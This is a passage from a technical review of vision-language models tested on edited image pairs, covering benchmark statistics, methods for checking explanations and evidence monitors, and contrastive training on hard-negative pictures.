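Sixteen of the models also took a sequential test, in which they answered the question about the original image, then received the edited image and the same question in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus kept its first answer 39.2% of the time, compared with a collapse rate of 6.8% in separate requests. The rate rose from 27.6% to 48.4% for GPT-5-mini, but only from 10.1% to 11.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the five tool-using models built from it, it rose from 43–53% to 76–94%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 50.6% to 13.2%.

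Zhu and colleagues point out that the two rates have different denominators, so they aren't strictly comparable. The difference in denominators can't explain the rise for Qwen3.6-Plus, though. In separate requests, the model collapsed in about 6% of all pairs and got both answers wrong in another 6%. Even if all those double errors were repeated answers, the model repeated itself in no more than 12% of pairs.

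Its pair accuracy also fell, from 80.2% to 49.3%. Truncation may account for some of the drop, because the sequential protocol apparently allowed only 1,024 tokens per response. But truncation produces blank answers, so it doesn't explain the repeated ones. The simplest explanation for those is that the model anchored on its earlier answers. Anyone using such a model to compare photographs taken before and after a repair would do better to start a new conversation for each photograph.

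### CW-Bench and the product of two accuracies

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* reports scores for three large models and one small one on CW-Bench's 594 test pairs, which are mostly edited photographs. The product column is accuracy on the originals multiplied by accuracy on the edited pictures.

| Model (reported September 2026) | Originals | Edited | Product | Pair accuracy | Flip rate |
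|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0% | 72.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4% | 79.6% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.1% | 79.3% | 57.1% | 57.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.0% | 79.5% | 49.2% | 47.6% | 46.1% |

Single-picture accuracies allow a wide range of pair accuracies, though the paper concludes that the large models' correctness doesn't survive a change of evidence and that their pair accuracy is "far below what their per-world accuracy promises". Given Kimi-K3's accuracies on original and edited pictures, its pair accuracy could have been anywhere from 43%, if it never got both pictures of a pair wrong, to 70%, if it solved the edited version of every original it solved. If success on one picture were independent of success on the other, pair accuracy would be the product of the two accuracies, which is 51%. The observed figure is 50%, and the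 other three models are just as close to their products.

The pair accuracies are close to the product of the two single-picture accuracies, as they would be for two unrelated questions, so they add almost no information beyond the single-picture accuracies. The paper suggests that the fault comes from on-policy distillation, a training method in which a student model learns from a teacher's judgments of the student's own responses. These accuracies are poor evidence for a special fault of that kind.

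These results don't rule out a problem with the models either. Two nearly identical pictures with the same question should be easy together or hard together, which would raise pair accuracy above the product of the accuracies on each side. This happens in other tests. In VisualFLIP, all 12 closed models had pair accuracy above the square of their average accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 81% on pairs, compared with a square of 77%. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (2026), which edits three-dimensional scenes, the best model got 75.8% right on each side and 70.3% of 1,820 pairs, compared with a product of 57.5%. It was right on 93% of the edited scenes whose originals it had solved. For Kimi-K3 on CW-Bench, that figure is 71%, slightly below its accuracy on all the edited pictures.

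Something on CW-Bench must be cancelling the expected link. Repeated answers would have this effect, because an answer given twice can be right only once. Faulty pairs would too, because when an edit fails, a model that describes both pictures correctly is marked right on the original and wrong on the edited one. In the ten invented pairs, the product of the two accuracies (49%) is close to the pair accuracy (50%), even though the model repeated its answer in three pairs.

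The collapse rate would help here, but calculating it requires the answers themselves, and these figures only show whether they were right. For Kimi-K3, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 46%.

The flip rate depends heavily on accuracy, although the paper offers it as a way to separate inconsistency from raw accuracy. If a model's successes on the two pictures are independent and its accuracy on each is p, its flip rate is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a model that is right half the time, and 18% for one that is right 90% or 10% of the time. The flip rate also can't be smaller than the difference between the accuracies on the two pictures. For DeepSeek-V4.1, that difference is 25 points, which accounts for more than half of its flip rate.

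CW-Bench has a control that replaces the question with one unrelated to the edited region, so the edit no longer changes the correct answer. Kimi-K3 passed 62.1% of these pairs, DeepSeek-V4.1 64.3%, Qwen3.8-27B 69.9% and Qwen3.5-4B 59.9%. A model presumably also fails a pair if it gives the same wrong answer to both pictures, without reacting to the edit, so the remaining 30–40% should not all be counted as false flips. Separating the two cases would require knowing the model's accuracy on the new questions with the original pictures alone.

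### Why the edited pictures were easier

All four models did better on CW-Bench's edited pictures than on its originals. Kimi-K3's difference is only 17 pairs and may be chance. DeepSeek-V4.1 got 215 pairs right only on the edited side and 65 only on the original side, a difference too large to be chance.

The planner's preference for clearly visible changes is probably one reason for the gap. The source questions widen it. Some come from collections meant to train models to see fine details, so the answer for an original image may depend on something small or obscure.

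Errors in the source datasets could also contribute. If the recorded answer for an original image is wrong, a model that reads the image correctly is marked wrong. The recorded answer for an edited image is less likely to be wrong, because the editor made the image to fit that answer.

A less favourable explanation is that some models already favoured the wrong option that the planner picked. Suppose the options for what a man is holding are an umbrella, a newspaper, a violin and a fish, and a model tends to guess "newspaper" when it can't identify the object. If the edit replaces the umbrella with a newspaper, the model will be wrong before the edit and right after it, without using the evidence in either picture. A tester could check for this by asking the questions without any picture and counting how often each model chooses the planned answer.

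The generator may also draw cleaner, more typical objects than a camera records. To test that, a benchmark builder could use the same generator to redraw the originals without changing their answers, as *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* did, and see whether the gap shrinks. Until someone runs that test, a high score on CW-Bench's edited pictures is only a weak sign that models cope well with changed evidence.

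### Errors that follow expectation

PriVE-Bench, which Sun and colleagues published in July 2026, gives each altered picture a correct answer and a predicted wrong answer, which is what is usually true of the object. The prior-following error rate is the share of responses that give the predicted wrong answer. Unlike the collapse rate, it can be calculated without the model's answer to the original picture, but it leaves out wrong answers that the builders didn't predict.

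Averaged over five subject areas, each of the eight models gave the usual answer on 51–69% of altered pictures. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, at about 51%, and each made other errors on only 2%. Models did worst at counting. GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the originals but only 15.1% of the altered pictures. It gave the usual number in 84.5% of the altered pictures, close to what a model would do if it gave the same answer to both versions. These are not typical error rates, because the prompts recalled the usual answer and the team switched reasoning off where it could.

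Sun and colleagues also showed models the original and altered pictures together, without saying which was which, and asked them to compare the two. Seven of the eight models improved. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 54.5%, and its prior-following errors fell by 8.2 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, those errors fell by 18.7 points but accuracy rose by only 10.1, so nearly half of the avoided errors became unclear or off-target answers.

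The benefit depended on the subject. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 29% on counting but fell from 53% to 35% on missing parts, where only GPT-5 improved. The team suggests that the intact original may activate a model's knowledge of how the object normally looks.

Showing both pictures also changes the task from reading one picture to finding a difference, so a good score doesn't show that the model would have detected the change on its own. The models also had both pictures available in VisualFLIP's sequential test, but most did worse, possibly because they had already answered before seeing the second picture.

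A closer view of the altered region helped only some models. Accuracy rose 4.5 points for GPT-5 with a crop and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 with a panel that included an enlarged view. For the six open-weight models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by −5.7 to +0.5 points.

Familiarity with a particular photograph can also bias a model's answer. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the faces of public figures in famous pictures with synthetic ones. In results from September 2026, Kimi-K3 still named the original person in 62.1% of responses when asked who was in the picture. The rest of the scene points to that person, so the answer is less clearly wrong than a miscount. But even when Kimi-K3 had rejected the new face on its own, it judged the full photograph authentic 63.6% of the time.

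### Scores from October 2026

On 3 and 4 October 2026, Luo and colleagues tested the most recent models that have scores on edited pairs, using photographs with an essential part missing. They report accuracy separately for the originals and the edited photographs, not for pairs. Because the models got nearly all the originals right, the other measures must fall within narrow ranges. The ranges below are calculated from the published accuracies, treating "clearly visible" and "hard to see" as the same answer.

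| Model (tested October 2026) | Edited pictures right | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 67–70% | 28–33% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 57–60% | 37–43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 53–54% | 45–47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 44–50% | 47–56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 47% | 53% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 44–46% | 53–56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 42–45% | 53–58% |
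| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 42–43% | 57–58% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 36–40% | 59–64% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's collapse rate here is about nine times what GPT-5.5 scored on VisualFLIP in May, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's models got worse. There are only two possible answers here, so every pair on which a model gets exactly one answer right counts as a collapse. These edits also contradict a strong expectation, while most of VisualFLIP's puzzles show nothing familiar that a model could answer from memory.

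The wording of the question could cause these errors, since naming a part suggests that it is there. To test this, Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming any parts in the prompt. The models ranked in the same order as before. After correction for parts they omit even when present, they detected 40–67% of the absences.

Other changes to the prompt can also change scores substantially. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from 2025, detected 29.4% of the missing parts with the standard prompt. With a prompt describing it as a careful visual inspector and asking it to work step by step, it detected 45.6%, but it also falsely reported missing parts in 7.5% of the original images, up from 2.9%. Rewording doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues replaced "How many legs does this animal have?" with an instruction to count the legs. The small Qwen model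 they tested still repeated its original answer in 120 of the 132 pairs where that answer had been right, compared with 131 of 138 with the first wording.

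## Testing explanations and evidence monitors with edited pairs

An evidence monitor reports what a model's answer depended on, for example by highlighting pixels or naming an object. A model's own explanation can also serve as an evidence monitor. These reports are hard to check because nobody can look up what the model actually used. With an answer-changing pair, however, the tester knows which region determines the correct answer.

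Suppose a photograph shows a dog in a wood with a stick in its mouth, and the question is what the dog is carrying. An editor replaces the stick with a ball and changes nothing else, so the correct answer must depend on the region around the dog's mouth. But the model may have answered "a stick" for the original photograph only because dogs in woods usually carry sticks. In that case, a monitor that highlights the mouth would identify the region that determines the correct answer, even though the model didn't rely on it.

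The tester therefore has to compare the monitor's report with the model's behaviour on the pair:

| Model's answer after the edit | Monitor's report | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to "a ball" | The dog's mouth | The report is right |
| Changes to "a ball" | Something else | The monitor missed evidence the model used |
| Stays "a stick" | The dog's mouth | The monitor reported evidence the model didn't use |
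| Stays "a stick" | Something else | The monitor was right to leave out the mouth |

Scoring a monitor only against the answer key would get the two "stick" cases backwards. Suppose a model updates its answer in 60 of 100 pairs. A monitor that always reports the answer-relevant region scores 100% against the key. One that reports it only in those 60 pairs scores 60%, although it matches the model's behaviour in every pair. A better score is the monitor's rate of reporting the region when the model's answer changes, minus its rate when the answer stays the same. The first monitor then scores zero and the second scores 100 percentage points.

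A single pair can't establish any of the four conclusions with certainty, because the answer may change for unrelated reasons, and evidence may have an effect too small to change the answer. The tester therefore also needs answer-preserving edits and, ideally, the model's probabilities. A model with a collapse rate near 0% or 100% is a poor choice for testing monitors, because it rarely produces one of the two outcomes.

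### Chest X-rays on which the model used the marked region

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of monitors in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They tested 11 attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the output, on X-rays where experts had drawn a box around a finding. The question was always whether the image showed evidence of that finding.

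The team kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor changed the area outside the box. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered directly, 2.3% of the questions passed. Across six small models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, 3,940 items remained.

The score is the area where the monitor's box and the experts' box overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. On one of the three datasets, the best existing method scored 39%. Its boxes contained 99.9% of the experts' region, but only 39% of the area it marked lay inside that region. A box around the whole picture would give much the same result. Occlusion, which covers parts of the picture in turn and records how the output changes, was more selective. About 60% of the area it marked lay inside the experts' region,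 but it missed almost two thirds of that region.

The team's method, MedFocus, blacks out named anatomical regions, such as the left lung, and measures how much less probable the model's original output becomes. It averaged 38% over the three datasets, compared with 25–26% for three existing methods after tuning. However, MedFocus has an advantage because it chooses among 11 regions taken from one of the test datasets. On another dataset, it beat occlusion by only about one point (14.9% against 13.6%).

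This test can reveal missed evidence but not false reports, because it leaves out every case in which the model ignored the region. It may also penalise a monitor unfairly because, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, the boxed region was necessary for the model's answer, but the model may have used other evidence too.

### Editing what an explanation cites

Ding and colleagues start from the monitor's report instead of an expert's box. Their Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing, published in October 2025, treats the model's explanation as the report:

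1. The model answers a question about a picture, then explains its answer in five or six sentences.
2. A language model picks out the visual concepts that the explanation cites and writes an edit instruction for each.
3. An image editor carries out the instructions.
4. The vision-language model answers and explains again, using the edited picture.
5. A language model judges whether the new answer is consistent with the edit, and whether the new explanation is. Each gets a 1 or a 0.

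The consistency score for a concept is the product of the two numbers, so a model that updates its answer but still cites the missing object scores zero.

The team ran 120 tests using OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge as well as the picture. The average scores were 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.56 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B, 0.50 for Pixtral-12B and 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B.

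They also scored Gemini 2.5 Flash with a different editor and a different language model:

| Language model for extraction and judging | FLUX.1 Kontext Max | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.555 | 0.584 |

The difference between the editors is within the margin of error, but changing the language model lowered the score by 7–12 points. The language model both wrote the edit instructions and did the judging, so the drop may come from harder tests, stricter judging, or both. The team concludes that testers should always use the more powerful language model. That may improve the edits, but a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was judging a closely related model.

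In September 2026, Ding and colleagues published a larger version with 160 questions from OK-VQA, 80 about driving scenes and 60 about spatial relations. It edits up to two concepts from each explanation, applying the second edit to the already edited image, and excludes edits that fail the pixel check described earlier. The overall score in the last column covers both edits.

| Model (reported September 2026) | Answer consistent, first edit | Explanation consistent, first edit | Overall score |
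|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V | 67% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 55% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% | 51% | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 58% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62% | 46% | 0.44 |

Every model gave consistent answers more often than consistent explanations. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, but the model repeated its answer and still cited the strings.

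Small gaps between models' scores mean little. Over five runs, Gemini's score averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each model also gets a different test, because the edits depend on its own explanations. A model that cites large, obvious features may get an easier test.

### When the old answer is still right

In the 2025 version, the output was supposed to change whenever the editor altered a feature that the explanation called decisive. This can penalise a correct answer. In one example from the team's prompt, a firefighter in full protective gear is holding a hose, and the suggested edit makes the person a woman and replaces the hose with a cello. She would presumably still be wearing the gear, so "firefighter" remains a reasonable answer. The edit also changes two things, although the prompt specifies only one.

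The 2026 version accepts an unchanged answer in cases like the car that lost its headlights, provided the new explanation doesn't cite the missing feature. This is a better rule, but it makes the judge's task harder, because the judge must decide whether enough evidence remains without seeing the picture. It has only the edit instruction and the model's responses, so it can't account for the firefighter's gear unless the text mentions it.

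To check the judge, two people assessed Gemini's responses. They agreed on 88 of the 100 cases that both could score, and the automatic score agreed with one person on 86% of cases and with the other on 88%. The paper also reports 94% agreement, but only on cases where the two people agreed, which are probably easier. The judge therefore seems about as reliable as a second person, at least for this combination of models. As in 2025, though, using a different language model changed the score by several points.

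Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A model could give the familiar answer every time and justify it with an accurate description of whatever the picture shows. The test also edits only what the explanation cites, so it can't reveal other evidence the model used. Suppose a model says a man is a doctor because of his stethoscope, but it relied on the hospital corridor behind him. After the editor removes the stethoscope, the model could still answer "doctor", cite his white coat and pass. To expose the omission, a tester would have to edit the corridor, which the explanation doesn't mention.

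Asking a model to compare the two pictures is another way to find unreliable explanations. For *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 pairs by inpainting and asked models whether the two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. On pairs with several changes, GLM-4.5V noticed a difference 92.5% of the time, but its reasoning scored only 58.3% for agreement with the actual changes. The agreement score measures whether an explanation describes the pictures accurately, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the model used what it described to reach its answer.

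### Attention maps on edited pictures

Many monitors display a model's attention, or how much weight it gives each part of the input. Agarwal and colleagues drew attention maps for SAAA, one of the three models they tested, on original and edited pictures. They wanted to see why SAAA's answers changed when the editor removed an irrelevant object. The maps were too diffuse to pick out any one object, and the team called them "not conclusive".

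Sharper maps don't solve the problem, because a model can attend to the altered part of an image and still give the wrong answer, as it did in Vo and colleagues' examples with flags, logos and animals. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found, on a larger scale, that deeper layers gave more attention to the relevant evidence than to the rest of the picture, whether or not the answer was correct. A monitor based on that attention would report the answer-relevant region in most pairs, including those where the model repeats its old answer, so its score on the difference measure described above would probably be close to zero.

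Scattered attention can be misleading too. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports scattered attention in about 22% of the correct LLaVA-1.5 answers examined. Most of these answered questions such as whether it was a rainy day, where the evidence is spread across the scene. In about 15% of the sampled failures, by contrast, attention was tightly focused on the right object.

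Attention can still help to locate evidence if the tester chooses the right attention heads, the units within each layer that compute attention separately. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) used pictures that contradict general knowledge and blanked out the patches that certain heads attended to most. The model then returned to the factual answer much more often than when random patches were blanked out. These heads were chosen because they help produce answers based on the picture, so the result doesn't support averaging attention over all heads.

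### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A monitor can also use a probe to read a model's internal state, but a June 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues shows why a correct reading may still be misleading. A probe could often find the true count in the middle layers of their smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, yet the model got the count right for only 6 of the 197 pictures with altered counts.

To find out whether that information affected the answer, the team compared two margins. The probe margin s is the probe's score for the edited count minus its score for the familiar count. The output margin t is the same difference in the model's own output scores. For each pair and each layer, they calculated how much the edit moved the margins:

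u = s(edited) − s(original)

M = t(edited) − t(original)

Suppose an edit gives an ostrich a third leg. At some middle layer, the probe margin rises from −3 to +1, so u is 4 and the probe now predicts "three". The output margin rises only from −5 to −4.5, so M is 0.5 and the model still answers "two".

If the information at a layer shapes the answer, pairs with a larger u should also have a larger M. An increase of one standard deviation in u went with an increase in M of only 0.12 in layers 12–23 of this 36-layer model, compared with 0.88 in layers 24–35. The strong link in the last layers is partly expected, because the model computes its output from the final layer. The weak link in the middle layers is more informative, because a probe can often recover the true count from those layers.

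The team's experiments with copying internal states also show that the edit had little effect on the output. Copying the final layer's state from the edited picture's run moved the output margin by 0.30 on average. Since that state determines the output, 0.30 is also the average effect of the edit itself. This multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by about 1.35. Odds of 1 to 20, for example, would become about 1 to 15, still far too low to change the answer.

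If a monitor reading the middle layers correctly detects that the model encoded the third leg, a user could therefore wrongly conclude that the answer depended on it. These probes are unlikely to be detecting traces of editing, because the team trained them on ordinary counting photographs. But the team counted a case if the probe found the true count at any of several layers, which gives it more chances to succeed by luck. The team ran the state-copying experiments only on the 3-billion-parameter model, although they found the same late link between u and M in the two larger models.

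The same study blurred pictures from 12 benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. Depending on the model, 29–48% of answers stayed the same at every step. If a model still answers "a stick" when the dog's mouth is too blurred to make out, there is reason to doubt a monitor that attributes the answer to the mouth. The monitor could still be right about the original picture, because the model may have used the stick while it was visible and guessed only after it disappeared.

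### Tracing evidence through a model's components

Edited pairs can also help researchers find the parts of a model that carry visual evidence. For V-SEAM (2025), Wang and colleagues edited objects, attributes and relations in photographs and asked yes/no questions about them, such as whether an object is red. They kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for the original photograph and changed its answer after the edit.

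They then ran the model on the edited picture and replaced some of the model's internal states at one layer with those from the original picture. If this raised the score of the original answer, that layer carried information the edit had changed. The two models tested, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, combined information about objects with the question mainly in layers 5–10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9–15.

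This time using the unedited pictures, the team also silenced individual attention heads and found that some heads helped and others hurt. The helpful heads tended to focus on the object in question, while the harmful ones often focused on the background. Silencing the ten most harmful heads raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 88.5%, while silencing ten random heads left it almost unchanged.

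V-SEAM measured that gain on the same questions it used to find the heads. On a separate benchmark, strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's accuracy by only about one or two points. The helpful heads might still make a better monitor than an average attention map, but this needs testing on pairs where the model fails to update its answer. V-SEAM excluded those pairs, but they make up most of Zhou and colleagues' set.

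### Systems that retrieve documents or take many steps

The tests above each use one question and one or two pictures, so they don't show whether a monitor would work on a system that searches for documents or acts over many steps. In such a system, an edit can change the inputs the system receives next.

Suppose a repair assistant reads the model number on a photographed machine, retrieves the manual and recommends a part. If an editor changes the number, the assistant retrieves a different manual, so the two runs differ in both the number and the manual. A monitor that reports only the manual may be right about the final step but miss the number that led to it. To test the two influences separately, a tester could change the number while supplying the same manual, then change the manual while keeping the number, and compare the monitor's report at each step.

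Existing tests of such systems cover only parts of this problem. *CrossModalQA* (2026) supplies or withholds whole images and texts. GPT-4o sometimes did better with the correct images alone than with the correct images and texts together. The paper attributes this to the image revealing something the model was supposed to work out in earlier steps. The importance of a piece of evidence can therefore depend on when the system receives it, and a single report at the end of a task would not show this.

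*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows evidence through several steps of visual reasoning. It keeps the model's response fixed and scores monitors by removing and restoring the tokens they rank as most important. This shows how much those tokens support the response the model already gave, but it can't show whether different evidence would have led the model to take a different next step, such as opening another manual.

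## Training on hard-negative image pairs

Developers train vision-language models on edited pairs, hoping to correct the faults the pairs expose. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned models on their erased-object pictures in 2019. Several later methods also train the model to match each picture in a pair with its own answer rather than the other picture's.

### Why a near-identical picture teaches more

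Many of these methods build on contrastive training. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, learned this way from 400 million captioned images. One network turns pictures into embeddings and another does the same for captions. During training, the program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and computes a score sᵢⱼ for every picture i and caption j, which is higher when their embeddings are more alike. The loss for picture i is

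−log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)].

The first loss is close to zero when a picture's own caption scores far above all the others. A second loss does the same for each caption, comparing its own picture with the other pictures. Researchers call the mismatched captions and pictures negatives.

Sahin, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enhancing Multimodal Compositional Reasoning of Visual Language Models with Generative Negative Mining* that random negatives are usually too easy. Suppose a batch of 400 includes a photograph of a seagull flying over water near a ship, and the other 399 captions are about kitchens, buses and so on. A model that detects only a bird can find the right caption. If that caption scores 12 and each of the others scores 2, the loss is 0.018, so the model learns almost nothing more from this picture.

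If a caption about a bald eagle flying over the same water replaces one of the other captions and scores 11.5, the loss rises to 0.49, and the model can't reduce it much without learning to tell a gull from an eagle. The eagle caption is a hard negative. An image can also be a hard negative, such as a copy of the photograph with an eagle painted in place of the gull, because the model must then match the gull caption to the right one of two nearly identical pictures.

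Hard negatives also make labelling errors more harmful. If the edit failed and the bird still looks like a gull, the same large loss trains the model to reject a correct match.

### Edited photographs or pictures made from scratch

Sahin and colleagues used ChatGPT to suggest replacements for objects in COCO photographs and an inpainting model to paint them in. They produced 82,010 captioned pictures from 12,656 photographs, then fine-tuned CLIP on batches that were half edited pictures and half ordinary COCO photographs.

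The team tested the fine-tuned CLIP model on Winoground, which has 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Fine-tuning raised the share of items where CLIP chose the right caption for both pictures from 30.75% to 34.25%. The share where it also chose the right picture for both captions rose from 8.75% to 10.0%, but fine-tuning on COCO alone reached 9.5%, only two items fewer. The fine-tuned model got worse at negation. On a test with wrong captions such as "not a dog", its score fell from 0.35 to 0.13, which the team attributes to the lack of such captions in the training data.

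Le and colleagues generated both pictures of each pair for COCO-Counterfactuals, also in 2023. In *TripletCLIP*, Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024) did something similar on a much larger scale. A language model made a small change to each caption in two collections of web images, and a fast generator drew 13 million new pictures from the changed captions. The team thought editing would take too much computation at that scale. Generating the pictures took about two days on 30 GPUs, or 0.4 GPU-seconds per picture. At CW-Bench's 24 seconds per edit, one worker would take almost ten years to make 13 million edits.

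Patel and colleagues also measured how much the negative pictures contributed. On SugarCrepe, a test of choosing between a correct caption and a slightly altered one, their baseline scored 54.1%, where guessing scores 50%. Adding only the negative pictures raised this to 56.3%, adding only the negative captions raised it to 61.7%, and adding both raised it to 63.5%. Most of the gain came from the captions, although a test of choosing captions naturally favours them. A separate score for matching pictures and captions doubled from 8.2 to 16.4 when both were added. The extra correct examples may explain this increase more than the hard negatives do, because the full method also trains on each generated picture as the right match for its own caption.

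Generating a picture from scratch can change anything a caption can describe, including how objects relate to each other, whereas Sahin and colleagues mostly changed single objects and backgrounds. But the generator often gets the picture wrong. For *BIVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) generated four candidate pictures for each altered caption in SugarCrepe. People then discarded 61% of the items, because either no picture fitted the caption or the chosen one also fitted the original caption. Reviewing 13 million pictures this way would be impractical.

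On the remaining items, CLIP without fine-tuning matched both pictures and both captions correctly 49.1% of the time. Sahin and colleagues' model scored 58.0%, but a CLIP model that Miranda and colleagues had fine-tuned on plain COCO photographs scored 61.0%. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning could account for most of the improvement in Sahin and colleagues' model. It doesn't prove that the edited pictures did harm, because the two models had different training recipes. Miranda and colleagues also trained a model on synthetic pictures and captions. It was better than CLIP without fine-tuning at matching captions to pictures and pictures to captions, but still far worse than people.

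Pictures made from scratch also share the main weakness of natural pairs. Everything in them changes, so the model can tell them apart by the background or the lighting. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by taking about 21,400 training examples with pictures made from scratch and using Qwen-Image-Edit to replace 91% of those pictures with edited versions of the originals. The edited pictures averaged 94.7 out of 100 in CLIP similarity to their originals, compared with 72.9 for the pictures made from scratch.

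They then trained two models on each set, using six training methods. The edited set gave the better overall score in all 12 comparisons, but by only half a point on average. The edited examples were also harder to learn, as the argument about hard negatives implies.

Even this comparison changes the answers as well as the pictures. In the edited set, the second answer is a minimal rewrite of the first, so the two answers are closer together. One of the six methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one for the same picture. It never compares two pictures, but it still gained 0.1 points on one model and 1.1 on the other.

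The small average also combines large gains and losses. On AMBER, a hallucination test, the first of the two models got 2 to 6 points better with every method at questions about whether an object is present, and up to 5 points worse at questions about relations between objects. Only 828 of the 19,453 edits changed a relation. On CRPE, another benchmark with both kinds of question, the changes were smaller and didn't follow this pattern.

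Deng and colleagues' own method, IC-VCO, addresses a mathematical problem in earlier attempts to apply DPO to pairs of pictures. Those methods keep the answer fixed and train the model to prefer the picture that it fits. DPO's derivation includes a term Z that depends on the picture and the question. It cancels when both answers belong to the same picture, but when the pictures m and m′ differ, it leaves

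β · log [Z(m, x) / Z(m′, x)],

where x is the question and β a constant. Earlier methods simply ignored this remainder. IC-VCO puts both pictures in one prompt and tells the model which one to answer about, so the term cancels again. With the edited set, it scored 1.2 points above the best alternative on one model and 0.5 points above on the other.

### Training on a model's own mistakes

Deng and colleagues took their wrong answers from an existing dataset, while Cui and colleagues collected those for DreamRealm from the model they were about to train. If the model's most probable answer to a question was wrong, they sampled more answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more common. They also added alternatives of the kind the question asked for, such as other colours or numbers, and removed duplicates. They then ranked the wrong answers by the average log-probability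 the model gave their tokens and kept the highest-ranked.

For one photograph of three elephants, the model's most probable wrong answers were four and two. An image editor then makes a separate picture for each selected answer, edited so that the answer is correct, and the pictures go through the checks described earlier.

Training uses a matrix of scores for each family, meaning an original and its edited versions. Tⱼᵢ is the average log-probability per token of answer j when the model sees picture i. The loss has three parts:

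- **Ordinary fine-tuning** raises the probability of each picture's own answer: L₁ = −(1/n) Σᵢ Tᵢᵢ.
- **Answer contrast** makes each picture pick out its answer: L₂ = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [exp(Tᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Tⱼᵢ)].
- **Picture contrast** makes each answer pick out its picture: L₃ = −(1/n) Σⱼ log [exp(Tⱼⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(Tⱼᵢ)].

Here n is the number of pictures in the family, and the total is L₁ + ½L₂ + ½L₃. If no edited picture passed the checks, the program leaves out the picture contrast and trains only on the original.

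Suppose a family has one edited picture, with a fourth elephant added, and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Original, three elephants | Edited, four elephants |
|---|---|---|
| "3" | 30% | 20% |
| "4" | 45% | 60% |

The model scores "4" higher than the other answer for both pictures. We compute answer contrast by comparing the numbers within each column. The right answer's share is 30/(30 + 45) = 40% in the original picture's column and 60/(60 + 20) = 75% in the edited picture's, so L₂ is 0.60. We compute picture contrast by comparing the numbers within each row. The right picture's share is 30/(30 + 20) = 60% in the first row and 60/(60 + 45) = 57% in the second, so L₃ is 0.54. L₁ is 0.86, and the total is 1.43.

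A model that ignored the picture would give each answer the same probability for both pictures. In a two-by-two family, neither contrast could fall below log 2, or about 0.69, however confident the model was. The two contrasts therefore reward the model for responding to the difference between the pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards this less directly, because its loss can also fall when the model learns which answers are common.

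Cui and colleagues compared several versions of the training data on Qwen3.5-9B. HallusionBench has 951 questions designed to provoke errors about pictures, MMVP has 150 pairs of similar-looking pictures, and CV-Bench-2D tests ordinary perception.

| Training data | HallusionBench accuracy | MMVP pair accuracy | CV-Bench-2D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 63.3% | 82.2% |
| Original pictures only | 62.2% | 62.7% | 79.6% |
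| With random edits | 70.8% | 69.3% | 80.4% |
| With edits from observed errors | 74.7% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
| Full set, with sampled errors too | 80.0% | 74.7% | 82.9% |

Basing the edits on the model's own errors clearly helped, since random edits left HallusionBench slightly below the untrained score. It is less clear why the full set did so much better than the edits from observed errors. The paper doesn't give the size of each set, but the full set is presumably larger, so some of the last 5.4 points may come from having more examples. On MMVP, the full set gained only one more pair.

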